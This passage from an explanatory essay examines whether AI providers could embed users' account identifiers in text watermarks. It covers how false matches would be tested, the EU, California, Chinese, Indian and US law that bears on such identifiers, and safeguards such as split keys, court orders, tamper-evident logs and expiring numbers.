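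The expert could then run the decoder on texts that the model certainly did not write, preferably of the same length and type as the disputed one. This can expose a badly flawed decoder, but it can't confirm a very low false-match rate. If 1,000 such texts produce no false match, the expert can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. Confirming a rate of one in a million would take about three million texts.

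When every account has its own key, a better check is to test the disputed text against all the other customers' keys. Nearly all of those customers must be innocent, so their keys serve as controls. Among 1.2 billion accounts, only about one should exceed z = 6 by chance. If dozens do, the formula is wrong for this text, perhaps because of repetition, as in the article about thrips. If the accused's account scores 9 and no other exceeds 6.5, coincidence is a weaker defence than arguing that someone stole the account or copied the text.

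The defence may also suspect that the provider changed the key or the account table after the dispute began. To guard against this, the provider could regularly publish a hash of both, which would change if either did. The expert could then recompute the hash from the files used in the test and compare it with the one published before the accusation. A match would rule out later tampering with those files, but the accused would still have to trust that nobody had misused the key to write the text.

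## Who may read the identifier, and what the law says

Normally only the provider can name the account behind a marked text, because it holds both the key and the table that matches account numbers to customers. Laws on AI, data protection and free speech limit what a provider may put in the mark and determine who can make the provider look up a name. The main laws on marking AI content, in the EU, California and China, do not require an account identifier in text.

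### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, so that people can detect that the content is artificial. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

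The article does not mention the user. In guidelines published on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) says the duty focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content". It says providers should not process information about the creator for marking and detection, and should delete any other personal data once detection is complete. The guidelines are not binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission means them to shape how national authorities enforce the law.

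The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) supplies the technical detail. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, and the European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The code requires signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. It exempts shorter text because current methods often can't mark it with even basic reliability, though Bontcheva and colleagues expect the threshold to fall. The threshold is for detecting a zero-bit mark, and embedding an account number usually takes more text.

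The European Commission also exempts source code, spelling corrections and translations. The EU duty therefore doesn't apply to text that a dissident writes himself and has a model translate, although Anthropic's watermark covers translations anyway.

For files that can carry metadata, such as PDFs, Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to record the name of the AI system, the company and the time of generation, "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If such information is strictly necessary, or a user asks for it, providers must comply with data protection law when they include it, and preferably put it in a separate field. Text pasted into a message loses the file's metadata, so these provisions matter little for tracing most scams.

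Logging is optional in the final version of the Code. The first draft required it "where necessary", according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). In the final version, Bontcheva and colleagues limit any log kept under the Code to the model's outputs and let users control what the provider logs and for how long. The log must also respect the protection of journalists' sources. Signatories make no general commitment to keep prompts, and a log alone does not satisfy the marking duty.

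Neither Article 50 nor the Code requires a user identifier or forbids one outright. A provider cannot justify an identifier as compliance with the marking duty, because the Commission's guidelines rule out processing creator information for that purpose. A provider that wants an identifier to investigate abuse must justify it under data protection law.

During the drafting, the human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) proposed that the Code require data about the tools, models and operations behind a piece of content, and treat data that leads back to a person separately. The final rules are looser, since the European Commission doesn't require providers to record a full history of the content.

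One passage in the guidelines does concern the user's identity. Article 50(1) covers AI systems that interact with people, and the European Commission expects AI agents to disclose both that they are artificial and "the person on whose behalf they are acting". The romance scam bot is arguably such an agent. However, the agent makes this disclosure openly to the person it is dealing with, and a scammer could tell the bot to give a false name. The Commission suggests that digital identity wallets could make such disclosures verifiable, which would help more with honest agents than with fraudulent ones.

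### What the detector would reveal

A signatory must also provide a detector. Under the terms set out by Bontcheva and colleagues, it must give regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups free access, with no limit on the number of requests. Because text watermarks are less reliable than other marks, a provider may restrict its text detector to verified experts from such groups, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

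This guarantee would cause trouble if the same watermark carried an account number, because the Code requires signatories to include any additional information in the watermark in the detection results. Read literally, that requirement would cover the account number. Data protection law would probably prevent its disclosure, so the practical course would be to keep the number out of the compliance watermark and embed it, if at all, with a separate key.

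Separate keys would also help when a provider closes. Bontcheva and colleagues require a signatory that retires its detector without a replacement to give it to the authorities, so that the authorities can still recognise old content. If the detector could decode account numbers, the authorities could decode them too, though they would still need the table to match the numbers to names. The European Commission wants to eventually have standard detectors that anyone can run on their own device, which would be even harder to reconcile with account numbers that only the provider should read.

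Under the Code, a provider may process text submitted to its detector only to find the marks, or for narrow purposes such as security, and must delete it immediately afterwards. Police who submitted a threatening letter would learn that Claude probably wrote it, but the provider could not use the letter to search its accounts. The police would have to request the user's name separately.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors interoperable. One option is a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use. Anyone trying to trace a text could also use the signpost to find out which provider to ask.

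### When an account number is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about a living person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. An individual's account number is personal data for the provider, even if it contains no name, because the provider has the table that links the number to the person. A number that stands only for a company usually is not personal data, because the GDPR protects only people, but a number for one of the company's employees would be.

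It is harder to say whether the number is personal data for an outsider who can read it but doesn't have the table linking numbers to users. The EU's highest court considered a similar question in 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, an EU agency collected comments from shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. The agency could match the codes to people, but Deloitte could not.

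The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) establishes that such pseudonymised data can be personal data for one recipient and not for another, depending on whether the recipient could realistically identify the person. The case concerned the EU institutions' own data protection regulation, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR uses the same definitions.

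A researcher who sees only an account number and has no lawful way to get the table may therefore not be holding personal data. The police probably are, because they can order the provider to name the customer. Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB* links the 2025 judgment to *Breyer*, a 2016 case about a website that stored its visitors' IP addresses. The court treated the addresses as personal data if the website had legal means to identify the visitor with the internet provider's help. The same reasoning might apply to a newspaper that could get a name by filing a criminal complaint.

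The duty to inform people, by contrast, depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify them at the time of collection, as the Court of Justice of the European Union has held. Even if nobody else could read an identifier, an AI provider would have to tell its users about it and explain its purpose and the likely recipients. A secret mark like the printer dots would be very hard to defend in the EU.

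The provider also needs a legal ground for embedding the number. Consent would not help much, because scammers would refuse it. The more likely ground is "legitimate interests", which requires the provider to show that the identifier is necessary and that users' rights do not outweigh its interest. A provider that already keeps conversations to detect abuse would have to explain what the identifier adds. A provider that deleted the conversations and kept only the table would have an easier argument.

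Deleting the provider's table would not always make the numbers anonymous. If the nurse has published a signed article that carries the same number as her unsigned complaint, anyone who can decode both texts can link them and identify her. Using a different number for each text prevents this.

The European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU's data protection authorities objected, in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, that the change would significantly narrow the concept. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition, but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. Under a narrower definition, the GDPR might no longer apply to some outsiders who read account numbers, but it would still apply to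 the provider, which holds the table.

A European government that required identifiers by law would face a different line of cases. The Court of Justice has repeatedly struck down laws that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications. In 2024 it was more permissive about IP addresses, allowing the French copyright agency Hadopi to obtain the names behind addresses used for illegal file sharing, provided that internet companies kept the addresses strictly separate from other data. It also required review by a court or independent body where linking names to files might reveal details of someone's private life.

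Supporters of identifiers could argue that an account number is like an IP address, because it leads to a subscriber and reveals little else by itself. But whoever looks up the number already has the text, which may be about the writer's health or politics. The condition about private life would therefore apply to many lookups, and the ruling supports requiring independent review at least as much as it supports the identifiers.

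### Content numbers in California and China

California law separates information about the system from information about the user more explicitly than EU law does. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. Its provider duties began on 2 August 2026 and cover images, video and audio but not text, as the National Law Review confirms. They are relevant here mainly as a model for a law on text.

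California Business and Professions Code section 22757.3 requires a provider to put a hidden disclosure in each AI-generated image, video or audio file. The disclosure gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The law does not require the user's name or account number.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.1* has a separate category, "personal provenance data", which includes personal information and any unique device, system or service information that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. An account identifier fits this description. ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act Arrives Alongside Europe's Article 50* explains that the detector providers must offer reports the system data it finds. The detector must not reveal personal provenance data, and the provider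 must not retain such data from the files people submit to it.

These rules restrict the detector more than the mark. The Act does not forbid providers from embedding personal data or keeping a private table that matches each file's unique identifier to the account that produced it. With such a table, investigators could trace an image to a customer even though the image contains no account number.

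China's rules are similar to the EU's but make it easier to trace text to a user. The labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text as well as images, audio and video. Providers must add a label to the file's metadata stating that the content is AI-generated and giving the provider's name or code and a content number. The measures encourage digital watermarks but don't require them. As in the EU, the metadata is lost when someone copies the text out of the file.

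The required label contains no user identifier, but other rules connect the content to a person. Under regulations in force since 2023, providers of services that generate or alter content must verify their users' real identities, for example through a phone number or an identity card. The labelling measures let users ask for content without a visible label. The provider must then make the user accept responsibility for labelling it and keep, for at least six months, a log of who received it. An official with a content number can ask the provider who received the content, and the provider will often have that person's verified name.

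A text watermark could carry a content number too. If 1.2 billion users each received ten answers a week, the provider would produce about 620 billion answers a year, and numbering them would take 40 bits. At 70% accuracy, the minimum text length would be about 340 tokens, up from 260 for an account number. But two texts by the same person would have unrelated numbers, so an outsider with a decoder could not link the nurse's complaint to her signed article. The provider would need a table of every answer, which at 16 bytes a row would take about ten terabytes a year.

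### India's search for the first sender

India's rule on messaging apps is closer in aim to user-level tracing, although it does not concern AI. Under the Information Technology Rules of 2021, a messaging service with more than five million registered users in India must be able to identify the "first originator" of a message. A court, or a government authority with the power to order interception, can order the service to disclose who that is.

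Under the rule, an order must concern a serious matter, such as national security, public order, rape or child sexual abuse material, and officials may not issue one if a less intrusive method would work. The service does not have to disclose the contents of messages or information about other users. However, a government authority can issue the order, so a judge isn't always involved.

To comply, a service must be able to trace everyone's messages, since it can't know in advance which ones an order will cover. WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in 2021, arguing that it would break end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from reading messages. In 2024 its lawyer told the court that WhatsApp would leave India if it had to break encryption.

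In 2019 the computer scientist V. Kamakoti suggested to an Indian court that WhatsApp attach the originator's details to each message, much as an embedded identifier would attach a user's account to AI-generated text. The details might be encrypted so that the company would reveal them only when a court ordered it. Manoj Prabhakaran, another computer scientist, objected that criminals could use modified apps to attach someone else's details. An AI provider can more easily prevent this because its own servers embed the identifier, but published attacks show that outsiders can forge some text watermarks too.

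Tracing under the Indian rule can also identify the wrong person. If a message came from abroad, the law treats the first person to send it within India as its originator, even though that person may only have forwarded it. The trade union officer's template letter raises the same problem.

### Anonymous speech in the United States

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets she had written against a proposed school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 under a law that banned anonymous campaign literature. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court ruled for her by seven votes to two. It held that the First Amendment protects an author's choice to remain anonymous, and that a state can't ban a whole class of anonymous political writing to prevent fraud by a few people.

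The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so McIntyre would have no constitutional claim against a chatbot provider that chose to mark her leaflet with her account number. She might have one against a law that required every provider to do so. Such a law would cover far more writing than Ohio's did, because it would apply to private letters and novels, not only campaign leaflets.

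Supporters of the law would answer that a hidden number does not expose the author to readers. They could cite *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Colorado rule requiring people who collected signatures for ballot measures to wear name badges. The court contrasted the badge with a signed statement that each collector filed with the state afterwards, which did not expose the collector to harassment while talking to voters. An account identifier is more like the statement than the badge.

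That comparison works well for someone afraid of hostile neighbours but badly for someone afraid of the government, because the government is most likely to obtain the name. No court appears to have decided which comparison applies to a hidden identifier in text.

When a provider already holds a writer's name, US courts protect the writer's anonymity mainly by making plaintiffs justify their requests. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a company seeking an anonymous critic's name must try to notify the critic, specify the offending statements and produce evidence for its claim. The judge then weighs the company's need for the name against the critic's right to speak anonymously. Many other states have adopted similar tests. The nurse's employer would have to pass such a test to learn her name through a defamation suit.

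Criminal investigators often have to meet a lower legal standard. Under the Stored Communications Act, they can use a subpoena to get a subscriber's name, address and payment details from the services it covers, and a prosecutor or agency can often issue the subpoena without a judge's approval. How far the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. A provider could also argue that an order to hand over existing records does not require it to decode a watermark, but a court could issue a broader order.

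### An identifier that only the provider can resolve

In the simplest arrangement, the provider keeps the key and the table to itself, which protects the nurse from her employer. The provider can also separate the two internally so that the engineers who run the decoder can't see customers' names.

A government that can compel the provider can identify a user with one order, without breaking the watermark, because the provider can decode the text and look up the name in a few seconds. Keeping the data abroad may protect users if the provider has no staff or assets in that government's country, but a large provider usually has some in every important market.

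### Splitting the key

To prevent the provider from acting alone, two bodies could each hold half of the key. A common method sets one half to a random string of bits and the other half to the difference between that string and the key. Either half alone is random, but together they give the key.

The US government tried splitting access between two bodies with the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device it announced in 1993. Each chip had its own key. The National Institute of Standards and Technology held one half and a unit of the Treasury Department held the other, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to calls. Both bodies belonged to the executive branch, so the split offered little protection against a president determined to misuse the keys. The programme failed commercially, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could forge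 the field meant to make their calls traceable.

Splitting works less well for watermarks than for telephone calls, because the provider must know what to write into each answer. If every account has a fixed payload, the provider can compute the payloads of all 1.2 billion accounts and compare them with the one in the disputed text. Neither the provider nor a government that compels it to run this search needs the halves held by the outside bodies.

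The provider could close this gap by encrypting the account number with a public key and new random values for each answer, then discarding those values. Only the two bodies together could decrypt the result. However, with standard elliptic-curve encryption, the payload would grow from 31 bits to nearly 290. At 70% accuracy, carrying it would take at least 2,400 tokens, or about 1,800 words, so even the 1,500-word essay would be too short.

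A shorter alternative is to give each answer a random 40-bit content number. The provider could have an outside body hold the records linking these numbers to accounts, and delete its own copy. A government that compelled the provider to hand over its records would then be unable to trace past answers without approaching the outside body, which could be in another country. It could still order the provider to stop deleting records from that day on, so the arrangement protects a complaint the nurse has already written better than one she writes after such an order.

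The outside body would also attract hackers, since its table would link every answer to an account. It could store each account as a code that only the provider can match to a name. Anyone who stole the table would then get codes instead of names, and an investigator would need both the outside body and the provider to cooperate.

### A court order for each lookup

A provider could promise to decode an identifier only when an independent judge has approved the request. This would stop the provider's employees from looking up users out of curiosity, and it would make an employer or an angry politician present evidence before learning a name. The judge could also ask how strong the match is.

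An order to read the identifier should be limited to a specific text and a specific suspected offence. This would rule out searching for everything a known person has written, which is much more intrusive. Someone with the decoder and a copy of the public web could, for example, search millions of pages for one dissident's identifier.

Under EU rules on electronic evidence that took effect in August 2026, a public prosecutor can order a provider in another member state to identify a user without a judge's approval, but an order for the content of messages needs a judge. It is uncertain whether these rules cover chatbots. If they do, a provider that had promised to identify users only with a judge's approval would have to challenge a prosecutor's order or break its promise.

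Requiring a court order to identify a user does little to protect users from a government that controls its courts, because judges will approve its requests. Even where courts are independent, a provider that promises to wait for an order still has the technical ability to identify users without one. The requirement is more effective if an outside body holds part of the data needed to identify a user and checks each order itself.

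### Notice and published counts

If the provider notifies the account holder before disclosing a name, the account holder can object, for example by reporting that someone stole the account. But notice would also give a scammer time to move money and destroy evidence, so the provider may have to delay it. A fixed limit, such as 90 days unless a judge extends it, would keep the delay from becoming permanent.

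Governments can often forbid providers from notifying individual users. In the US, a court can order a provider covered by the Stored Communications Act not to tell a customer about a demand for their data, and some national security demands have their own secrecy rules. General notice, such as announcing the identifiers in the terms of service, is harder to suppress. EU law would probably require that announcement, which lets the nurse choose another service before she writes anything.

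Published counts show whether lookups are becoming routine, but a total doesn't show whether the people traced were scammers or journalists. A better report would break down the lookups by country and suspected offence, and state how many requests the provider refused, how many texts yielded no reliable match and how many matches identified the wrong person.

A provider could hide lookups from such a count, so the decoder should write each one to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each entry would include a hash of the previous entry, and an outside auditor would regularly record the latest hash. Deleting an old lookup would change every later hash, so the log would no longer match the auditor's record. The log makes concealment harder, but an auditor couldn't use it to detect a second, unlogged copy of the decoder.

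Secrecy rules also weaken counts of government demands. US companies may report national security demands only in broad bands, such as 0 to 499, so a first lookup would not show up in the figures. Counts and notices also come after the decision to compel the provider, so they can embarrass a government that answers to voters but don't prevent the lookup.

### Identifiers that expire

Expiry protects old text even from a government that fully controls the provider, because the table linking identifiers to accounts no longer exists. The provider could give every account a new random number each month and delete each month's table after two years. Keeping 24 months of numbers distinct would take 35 bits instead of 31, which would raise the minimum text length at 70% accuracy from 260 tokens to about 295. A user's texts from different months would also be harder to link, because they would no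 longer share a number.

The numbers must be truly random. If the provider computed them from the account name and a secret key, it could recreate a deleted table for as long as it had the key. It would also have to delete any backups of the table. Destroying the identifier's key along with the table would be safer still, but the provider can do this only if the zero-bit watermark has a different key. It must keep the watermark's key because the Code requires any replacement detector to recognise previously marked content.

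A government can prevent data from expiring by obtaining a preservation order early enough, like the one OpenAI received in 2025. A shorter retention period leaves less data to preserve, but it also helps scammers whose victims wait too long to complain.

### An order to start marking

A provider that embeds no identifiers has none to decode, whatever order it receives. This protects existing text better than any safeguard on lookups. The protection is less secure for future text, because a government may order the provider to start embedding identifiers.

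The zero-bit watermarks that Anthropic and OpenAI now use would make it technically easy to trace one suspect. The provider could give that person's account a separate key and leave everyone else's unchanged. Because only one account would need testing, about 140 tokens could be enough to recognise the suspect's text. The suspect would see no difference in the answers.

Whether the law allows such an order depends on the country. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the government withdrew the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so no higher court decided the question. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act allows ministers, with a judge's approval, to issue notices requiring companies to build or maintain technical capabilities. Companies generally may not reveal that they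 have received one. In February 2025, after newspapers reported that Apple had received such a notice, the company stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain.

A targeted order of this kind would expose one suspect, while a universal identifier exposes everyone who uses the service, including people nobody suspected when they wrote. A government that has to name its target in advance can't trace a pamphlet by someone it hadn't named. That limit may protect a dissident more than any rule about who can look up the identifiers.
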